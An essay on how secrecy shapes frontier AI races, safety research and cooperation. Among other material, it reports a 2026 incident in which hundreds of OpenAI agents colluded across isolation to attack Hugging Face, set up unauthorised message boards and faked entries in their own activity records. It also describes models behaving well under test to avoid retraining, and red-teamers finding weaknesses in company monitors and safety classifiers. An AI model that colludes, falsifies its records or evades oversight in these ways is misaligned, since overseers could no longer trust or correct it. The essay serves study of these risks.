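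Secrecy makes restraint harder in their model, where new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. The longer this delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to abandon restraint. They assume that hidden capabilities bring neither profit nor risk until deployment. In practice, an unreleased AI model can bring both, since it can speed up its developer's research and cause accidents. The early profit would add to the temptation, though the risk might reduce it.

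The same economists studied detection more closely in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, a company that stops developing its technology can't start again, and the danger lasts as long as either company continues. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a certain point. Beyond that point, a company whose rival has stopped would rather stop too than risk continuing alone, so the first to stop can count on the other to follow.

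Slow detection undermines this. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% a year as long as either company continues. If one company stops and its rival takes a year on average to find out, the chance of disaster before the rival finds out is about 17%. If the rival takes a month, the chance is below 2%. The company that stopped also loses ground while it waits. When detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops, and disaster is then certain to come eventually.

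Faster detection can also make a race more dangerous, because a company that can quickly learn whether its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that when companies have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, better monitoring can at first break an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, though fast enough detection restores it. When trust is low, they find that the companies race to disaster in every equilibrium.

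Heads of AI companies may see their problem this way. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers committed neither company to anything, but they fit a situation where each company would stop if it could be sure the others would too. They would make less sense if each wanted to race whatever its rivals did.

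A leader could also offer its rival something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a deal in which the trailing side gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. They based it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear power to states that give up nuclear weapons.

Sharing discoveries with a rival has an advantage over paying it to stay out of the race, because the discoveries keep the rival strong enough to make a believable threat to return. If the leader only paid cash, the rival would fall further behind each year until it could no longer make that threat, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. When the rewards for coming first are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. It can work even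 if they monitor each other imperfectly.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States began its atomic bomb project partly because it did not know how far Germany had got, and Germany turned out to be far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1947 Newsweek article in which Albert Einstein, who had alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, said he would have done nothing to help if he had known that Germany would fail. This is the clearest historical example of ignorance about a rival contributing to a race, although we cannot infer from Einstein's regret what the American government would have done with better information.

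Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. They found that ignition was very unlikely, but Teller and some of his colleagues remained worried until after the first test in July 1945. Ignorance of Germany's progress had helped start the race, but Germany had already surrendered in May, so fear of a German bomb can't explain the decision to go ahead without further delay.

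The missile gap followed a similar course. In the late 1950s the United States Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

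Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. That is plausible for the early years, but the United States built nearly all of its intercontinental missiles, which numbered more than 1,000 by 1965, after learning in 1961 that it had overestimated the Soviet force. The government may have ordered some of them earlier and found them hard to cancel, and it probably also wanted a large arsenal for other reasons. The model is also about how safely rivals build a technology, and a larger arsenal doesn't show that the missiles were built less safely.

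Other cases suggest that seeing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States saw that it had fallen behind and sped up its own programme. Its launch that December failed, and another succeeded in January. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. Its secret programme did not set off a race with its rivals, although the United States was suspicious enough to stop supplying it with nuclear fuel.

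| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities hidden | Less risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons | More risk: the missile gap |
| Capabilities visible | More risk: the space race after Sputnik | Less risk: the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The model fits these four cases well, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and the cases differ in many ways besides what the rivals could see. For instance, South Africa had no neighbour close to building a bomb, so there might have been no race even if it had announced its programme.

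### What players do in simulated races

Role-playing exercises let researchers watch people handle secret projects. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn, the teams choose policies and decide how to divide up their AI research, and they can keep either decision secret from the other teams.

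Secret projects and deception were common in the games. One company signed a treaty promising not to advance its AI until it had finished all the safety research, then kept advancing it in secret. In most games, teams stole each other's research through cyberattacks, and governments also bribed employees. Secrecy therefore often failed to protect a lead, and the spying added to the mistrust between teams.

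Openness did not produce calm either, as technology companies almost always began to race when all research was public. In quite a few games, a team or alliance that learned its rival was about to reach the most advanced AI attacked to stop it. Armstrong and colleagues would predict something similar when competitors can see how close they are to each other.

Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and players often broke them. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply or try to cheat, and usually at least one important team cheated. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into checking compliance. In almost every game, facilitators also explicitly offered teams the chance to delay deploying their most advanced AI because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

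This is weak evidence about real developers. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many moves as they went along, and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The game was also implicitly zero-sum, and its rules allowed secret moves, so players had a reason to deceive and an easy way to do it. Nobody compared otherwise similar games with and without secrecy, so we can't tell how much difference secrecy made.

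The way the game ends may also make people look less cooperative than they are. Players know when the last turn is coming, and a team that cheats on that turn can't be punished later. Treaties often collapsed in the closing minutes, as repeated-game theory predicts. Real companies don't know when their race will end, but a company that believed it was about to build superintelligence might act as if it were on the last turn.

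The players' choices are more informative because at least 39 of the games included people with expert knowledge of AI, and many players already worried about its risks. If even they refused to delay for safety, concern about the danger may not be enough to restrain a leader in a competitive setting. But they had much less at stake than a real executive, and some may have just wanted to see how the story ended.

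### Seeing a rival's strength and seeing its behaviour

Whether visibility makes a race safer depends mainly on whether competitors only learn where they stand or can also enforce an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues study knowledge of a rival's *strength*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies also see what a rival *does*, such as whether it has stopped. Someone can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A benchmark score shows rivals how good a model is, but not whether its developer has cut back on safety tests or begun a larger training run. An inspector could confirm that a company was keeping to a limit on training without revealing how good its best model was.

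Armstrong and colleagues warned in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, and so make it harder for teams to reach an agreement when they need one. Their formulas leave out this effect, but one can estimate how large it would have to be to change their result.

Suppose teams in a visible race have some chance of reaching an agreement that makes both completely safe. If they fail, they race in full view of each other. Teams in a hidden race can't reach an agreement. With two teams and total enmity, the visible race is safer at µ = 4 only if the chance of an agreement is above 64%, because the hidden race is already fairly safe. At µ = 2, the chance has to be above 20%. At µ = 1, the two races are equally dangerous without an agreement, so any chance of reaching one makes the visible race safer.

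## What does secrecy do to safety research?

Secrecy limits which AI systems safety researchers can study and how many people can check their work. In 2026 several developers let outside experts work with their internal systems, and some of the experts found weaknesses that the companies' staff had missed. It is harder to say how much secrecy reduces safety research. The best measurements of this kind of effect come from Second World War patents, not from AI.

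### Studying last year's model

Researchers outside a company can usually study only what it has released. If a dangerous behaviour first appears in a model the company keeps in house for six months, outsiders start work on it six months late. By then the company may be relying on a newer model. A method for catching a model's lies that works well on the released model might also fail on a stronger, unreleased one that can detect when researchers are testing it.

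The delay matters more when AI helps to build AI. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned internal model, one that does not reliably have the goals its developers intended, could distort safety research or corrupt the training data of its successors. Outsiders who later found a problem in a successor might need to examine the earlier internal model, which they had never seen.

Scientists normally check a surprising result by repeating the experiment, but nobody can do this properly for the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the main model was internal to OpenAI. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. It was reasonable to lock up a model that had just helped break into another company, but doing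 so also rules out the experiments most likely to explain why the model took part.

If a company restricts its newest model to a few teams, its own safety staff may be no more able to study the model than outsiders are. Outsiders have little evidence of how often this happens, because a company that hides a model from most of its staff is unlikely to disclose who has access.

Secrecy can also lead researchers to leave a company. Some of Google DeepMind's staff left because of its publishing restrictions. A safety researcher who leaves for a university can publish freely, but loses access to the models that most need study.

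### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that secrecy would leave too few people to notice a disastrous mistake.

His first premise is that there is a good chance someone will train AGI before 2030. He defines AGI as a system that matches the best human experts at every cognitive task. Anyone who thinks AGI is decades away will find the argument less urgent, though much of it also applies to weaker systems that speed up AI research.

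Kokotajlo then predicts that the developer will keep its AGI secret for some months. In April 2025 he guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for about three to nine months before the public heard of it. GPT-4's six months are in the middle of that range, and Anthropic's Model 2 had reached the low end by November 2026, but two models are too few to test his guess well. He expected developers to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown.

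Large secret projects tend to leak. Google's staff exposed Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Kokotajlo thinks an AGI project would need fewer people than those projects did, because the AI could do much of the research.

If he is right, only a few dozen people would be responsible for making the system safe and for checking that it was. An equally small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. These decision-makers might have to choose, for example, whether to spend a lot of time and money rebuilding the system so that people could follow its thinking, even if that made it less capable.

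Kokotajlo expects the developer to tell the president about the project, even if the developer's leaders have bad motives. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew might regard the whistleblower as a traitor. Officials would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them could leak.

His last premise is that some of the mistakes this group could make might lead an AI system to hide them. Many faults stay visible until someone fixes them, but a system with goals that nobody intended might behave well in tests so that its developers did not retrain it. Kotajlo expects hurried and largely automated development to produce at least a few such faults. He thinks a single one could be catastrophic in a very capable system with wide access.

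Kokotajlo concludes that the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is safe. Even if they were right about its safety, they would hold unprecedented power. He also gives rough probabilities for different kinds of failure, but they are hard to use because they add up to 95% and their numbering doesn't match his list.

The argument relies heavily on the idea that a small group will miss faults that a large one would catch. Suppose 30 insiders each have a 2% chance of noticing a particular fault. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 45%. Adding 1,000 outsiders who know much less, and have only a 0.1% chance each, raises it to 80%.

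These numbers are invented, and real reviewers are not independent. People with the same training and assumptions tend to miss the same things, so a few reviewers who think differently may be more useful than many who think alike. Adding outside reviewers will not help if a fault shows up only in training records they can't read.

### What Kokotajlo would do about it

Kokotajlo used to think openness was more dangerous than secrecy, because it would intensify a race that someone might win by cutting corners. By 2025 he believed rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expected China's government to learn about an American AGI project whether or not the American public did. He points out that the Manhattan Project was better hidden from Congress than from the Soviet Union.

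He proposes a compromise between secrecy and releasing everything. The company would protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that terrorists could not run it. But its chief executive would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once its models reached certain scores on chosen benchmarks, the company would publish the best results of its internal models. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. It would publish a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission.

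Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The lower figure is easy to believe. If 10,000 researchers each spent two hours a week on the models, they would do the work of 500 full-time staff, more than ten times as much as a team of 40. The upper figure would take tens of thousands of full-time researchers, or a great deal of help from AI. Kokotajlo was not confident in his argument and was even less confident in the proposals.

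### Objections

Several people who replied to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* challenged its argument. One pointed out that American companies may not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they could learn a lot from Kokotajlo's measures, such as which line of research works. They could also use the published results to raise money, and they could train their own models on a leading model's answers.

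Another commenter replied that a rule for all companies should be judged by its effect on the whole industry. On this view, the case for the rule depends on how much more the leader would spend on safety if its American rivals were further behind, and whether this would outweigh the benefit of alerting people outside the industry. The first commenter was sympathetic but worried that companies that guard their secrets well may also take more care over safety, so the most careful companies could lose the most under a disclosure rule.

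Kokotajlo's own answer, that everyone is already racing as fast as they can, seems too strong. Anthropic has said that it delayed the early training of a recent model for security work, and a company that sometimes slows down can also speed up when it learns that a rival is ahead.

Another objection in the replies was the risk of misuse. Some safety research needs a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, and companies have been unwilling to share such versions with academics. A defender of the proposal suggested monitoring the researchers and limiting how much each could use the model. The objector agreed that this could work, especially if people also used AI to help audit about one in a thousand conversations. Even the defender still worried about biology, because a company would find it hard to vet 10,000 people, and one of them might need only a few answers to do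 serious harm.

Outsiders can often guess roughly what the next model will be able to do, but they can't examine how it behaves. Another commenter doubted that progress is secret, since everyone knows that developers are working on longer tasks, better memory and fewer errors. That is a fair point about capabilities, but someone could have predicted in 2025 that AI agents would soon manage longer tasks without predicting that hundreds of them would attack another company together.

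A more serious objection is that insiders with full access may do better research than outsiders. Insiders can look at the training data, retrain a model to test an idea and ask colleagues what has already failed. An outsider who can only send questions to a finished model might spend months rediscovering what the company already knows. This is a good reason for a safety researcher to join a frontier developer. But outsiders can also have some of this access, and several had it in 2026.

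### What outsiders found when companies let them in

David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer his questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR wrote about the exercise in March. None of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report for its model Claude Opus 4.6.

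OpenAI later allowed a similar test. An October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* describes how one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also found several new vulnerabilities.

Government testers have had similar results with safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American government AI institutes access to non-public versions of their classifiers, which are programs that screen for forbidden uses of a model. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found several ways around the classifiers, and that the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

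These cases show that a skilled person with access and a few weeks can find faults that a company has missed. They don't show that the person has to come from outside, because no company is known to have given its own staff the same task and the same three weeks. Companies also choose which outsiders to let in, and one that expected an embarrassing result might not invite anyone.

Evaluators can get much more access than customers do. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when METR assessed four companies' internal models in early 2026, it could also read the models' raw reasoning. That reasoning may reveal a plan that a model's final answer leaves out.

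The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed public example of what researchers can learn with access, and of how the terms of that access can limit their results. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. As usual, METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. It said it had redacted nothing from these records, though most were missing a small part of the agent's activity.

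Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how a program would score their test, rather than to steal the answers. Agents had also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small faked entries.

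More access made the investigation more accurate. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied only about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators questioned this selection, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more data, and they revised their report substantially. For example, they had thought that a word in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. A team with only the first records could easily have published a confident but mistaken account.

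OpenAI kept a good deal of control over the published version. It agreed on seven questions with the investigators and ruled out others, such as how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. It could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the visit. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

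The investigators also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from asking for help after an accident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need a company's permission have a reason to be gentle with it, even if the company isn't paying them.

The three investigators also had only six days to review more than a thousand very long records, so they relied on AI agents to do much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. A longer visit, or records that other researchers could also read, would have made the analysis easier to check.

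### Secret patents in the Second World War

Nobody has measured how much secrecy reduces AI safety research, but *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) measured a similar effect on invention. In July 1940 Congress allowed the American patent office to order inventors to keep a patent application secret if publication might harm the country's defence. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. Inventors could not get a patent while the order lasted, and could go to prison for disclosing the invention. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

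Gross compared secret patents with open ones from the same year and technical field, then checked whether the secret ones did worse the longer their orders had lasted, measured mainly by whether later patents cited them. He could compare different lengths of secrecy because most orders ended at the same time, so an invention from 1940 could spend five years in secrecy while one from 1945 might spend only a few months. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy.

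Long secrecy reduced later work. Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945, which were hidden for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, relative to open patents of the same age and field. Longer secrecy made no difference to how often companies cited their own secret patents, which suggests that it reduced later work by keeping other inventors from learning about the inventions.

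The effect appeared in patents from three or four years after the secret application and then faded. Inventors eventually returned to the ideas, but a generation of follow-on work was missing.

Gross found no such effect for companies that did research for the war effort. These companies were sometimes allowed to share secret inventions, according to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), which summarizes an earlier version of the study. If that explains the difference, AI developers might avoid much of the harm from secrecy by sharing their models with a limited group. But the contractors also differed from other companies in other ways, such as having the government as a customer.

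Secrecy orders also made companies less likely to patent in the affected fields. Gross's estimates imply that a company whose wartime applications in a field had all been made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a company with almost none made secret, after adjusting for their pre-war records. Small companies and those without government contracts reacted most, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks many cut back their research, because large companies would have reacted more strongly if only patenting had changed. Safety researchers might also leave a field if they could neither publish their results nor see anyone use them.

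The orders seem to have kept the inventions hidden. Gross traced technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that they did not become more common in books and other patents until 1945.

The comparison with AI is loose. The wartime orders took away patent rights as well as publicity, so lost profits may explain why some companies left. An AI developer chooses its own secrets and can keep selling its products. Most unreleased AI models stay secret for months rather than years, although AI moves much faster than wartime chemistry did. The study also misses the earliest follow-on work, because American patents did not list citations until 1947.

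A bigger problem is that Gross counted every kind of follow-on invention. Keeping an AI model secret may hold back dangerous imitations as well as safety research, and a study of patents can't show which effect would be larger.

### What employees can say

When a company gives outsiders no access to its work, they depend on its employees to report problems. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company. People who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

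Within days, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would. It also released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity.

A promise not to criticise a company forbids even criticism based on public facts. After OpenAI dropped this restriction, former staff could say they thought the company was careless. They still had a duty of confidentiality, so they could not publish the test results that might have proved it.

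In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and six who stayed anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff discuss risks openly. They also asked companies not to punish employees who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these mostly cover illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks.

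Companies have some reason to resist the last request, because an employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed and might reveal something useful to a rival or attacker. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. But if companies could punish every such disclosure, an employee with clear evidence of danger and an uninterested board would have no safe way to warn anyone else.

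By 2026 employees were talking, but outsiders often could not check their claims. In November, people told Axios anonymously that unreleased models were nearly impossible to control. Readers had to decide how far to trust this without knowing who the sources were or being able to see the models.

Employees could say more to the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who interviewed nine researchers in some depth. Several said that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, two months before the attack. This suggests that the attack grew out of existing behaviour. But the agreed questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and Wijk and colleagues mention these accounts only in a footnote.

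## Can developers cooperate on safety while keeping secrets?

AI developers can warn one another about dangers without revealing how they build their models. Agreeing to slow down is harder, because each company must believe that its rivals are slowing down too and be able to notice if they speed up again. By early December 2026 the heads of several companies had called for shared limits on AI development, but there was no public sign that any two companies had agreed on one.

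### What makes rivals likelier to cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes safety as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each may gain by cutting corners. The three researchers, who then worked at OpenAI, use "cooperation" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, so companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on everything else.

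"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five conditions that make cooperation more likely. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to be careful, and if it would gain a lot when everyone is careful and lose a lot when nobody is. It is also more likely to cooperate if it would lose little by being careful when a rival is not, and gain little by cutting corners when a rival is careful.

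These conditions come from comparing the company's expected payoff if it is careful with its expected payoff if it isn't. Let *p* be the probability the company assigns to its rival being careful. The outcome is worth *a* to the company if both are careful, *b* if only the company is, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is. The company should be careful if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. The table applies this rule to invented payoffs.

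| When a rival's cheating comes to light | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Trust needed (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | above 67% |
| Early enough for the careful company to respond | 10 | 3 | 8 | 4 | above 33% |
| Early enough to cost the cheater much of its gain as well | 10 | 3 | 6 | 4 | above 20% |
| Only after the cheater has built a large lead | 10 | 0 | 11 | 4 | no level is enough |

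Secrecy lowers trust because a company can't see whether its rivals are keeping their word. It also increases what a company loses by being the only careful one and what it gains by being the only careless one, because a hidden breach lasts longer. In the last row, a company does better by cutting corners even if it is certain its rival will be careful.

Secrecy can also hide how badly a race might end for everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for coming to favour slowing down, which were the attack on Hugging Face and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thought every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. He could draw that lesson from a competitor's accident only because it had become public.

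Askell and colleagues point out that if one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and that suspicion prompts suspicion in the same way. Real agreements also leave some cases unclear, so a company may think a rival has cheated when it has not. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely. A company that sees a competitor buy 100,000 chips, for example, can't tell whether they are for a forbidden training run or for serving customers.

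Competitors in some industries share safety lessons. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and helps their operators learn from one another. Askell and colleagues describe it as generally more successful than Responsible Care, a similar scheme in the chemical industry, and suggest that this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties. Nuclear operators probably also have less to hide from each other than AI companies, because power stations in different regions rarely compete for the same customers.

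### Sharing findings about safety

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published their results on the same day in August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's testers. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made up more facts. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. It also found that every model except o3 was to some degree too eager to agree with users.

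The exercise showed that direct competitors can look for faults in each other's work and publish what they find, including results that favor the other side. But the companies had to reveal few secrets, because customers could already use all the models tested. OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month, and the tests did not cover it. A company that wants an outside check on an unreleased model would probably rather ask a non-profit such as METR than its main competitor.

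The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives companies a private way to share warnings. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could be dangerous. Sharing most of this gives rivals little competitive advantage. If Google learns of a phrase that gets past OpenAI's safeguards, it can protect its own customers but can't use the phrase to build a better model. News of a dangerous capability is more sensitive, because rivals also learn that the capability is achievable. The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't judge how often members warn each other or what they leave out.

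Publishing safety work can also help competition improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief Dario Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. He writes that after a few recruits do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This can work only for practices that job applicants know about. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi) objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, and so encourages others to race as well.

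### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

OpenAI can't act on this promise if the other project hides its progress. Suppose OpenAI looks at a rival's released models and puts its chance of reaching AGI within two years at 40%. Seeing the rival's internal models would raise that estimate to 60%. By the Charter's example, OpenAI should stop competing, but it will carry on because it doesn't know how close the rival is.

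Hidden aims are just as much of an obstacle. A project's stated good intentions prove little, so OpenAI would need evidence of how the project trains its models, the results of its safety tests, and who would control the resulting system. Without that evidence, OpenAI might help a project that was careless or planned to use AGI to seize power.

Anthropic was the obvious candidate for assistance under OpenAI's Charter in 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought it was winning the race in September. But Anthropic had good reason to keep evidence about its pace of research from a close rival, and it redacted some from METR's report on the subject. OpenAI would have needed that evidence, among other things, to apply the Charter. A leader that proves how close it is to AGI also takes a risk, because OpenAI alone decides whether a project is value-aligned. If OpenAI decides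 that the leader is not, it will have learned only that it needs to go faster.

The promise seems to have little practical force today. There is no public sign that OpenAI has applied it to any project or named a rival that might qualify. The limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would restrict every developer, including OpenAI, and would not require OpenAI to help whichever one was ahead. It is unclear whether the company still regards the 2018 wording as binding.

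### OpenAI publishes a measure of its progress

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which shows how well each generation of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards had learned to predict text. Hindustan Times says frontier companies usually guard this kind of information as a trade secret. Pachocki wanted other companies to publish the same measure and to agree on limits based on it.

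A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. To test it, researchers give it text kept out of its training and check what probability it gave to each token that came next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0, so a lower score is better. A score of 0.69 means that the model is about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

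The table lists the scores in Pachocki's post and what he associated with each. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model assigns to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
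| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities expected, but nobody knows which |

The scores look close together partly because many tokens are easy. Any decent model can predict a closing bracket in a line of code, so a small change in the average may reflect a much larger improvement on the hard tokens.

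According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After it moved to a model that scored about 0.76, answers began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expected more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 and admitted that OpenAI might not be testing for them. He also thought AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expected methods for checking a model's behaviour to get worse as models became better at noticing when someone was testing them.

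He therefore proposed that developers promise not to cross certain limits on perplexity and other measures until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a "concrete milestone". His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something wrong. Developers would later agree on further limits, each with its own conditions.

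Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". They could see, for instance, that OpenAI's pretraining had improved much faster in 2026, which OpenAI attributed mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. A rival that had doubted whether pretraining could still bring large gains now had a good reason to spend more on it. But the scores did not show how OpenAI had achieved the improvement.

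### Would a limit on perplexity work?

Perplexity has some advantages as a basis for limits. A company can measure a model's perplexity before releasing the model or even using it internally, so a limit could cover models that the public never sees. Benchmarks also go out of date as models reach the top score, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years.

The biggest weakness of a perplexity limit is that it covers only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable because OpenAI had taught it to reason at length before answering. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki listed this weakness himself, and his proposal allows for other measures, but he did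 not say which ones or how much weight each should have.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because companies use different test data and their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, and the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 80 for each. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their scores are 0.80 and 1.00, even though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text with GPT-4o, and that some people worry the graph does not correct for this.

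Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test because the text comes from the company's private code. Anthropic, for example, could run its own models on that text only if OpenAI shared it. The sample is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worried that the shape of the curve might result from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but accepted it was possible.

Some text is impossible to predict with certainty, so there is a lowest score that a model could reach, but nobody knows what it is. If the floor were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would close 38% of the remaining gap. If it were 0.66, the same step would close 60%. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's warning that near the floor, "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence". A limit that looked cautious might therefore still allow a dangerous jump in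 intelligence.

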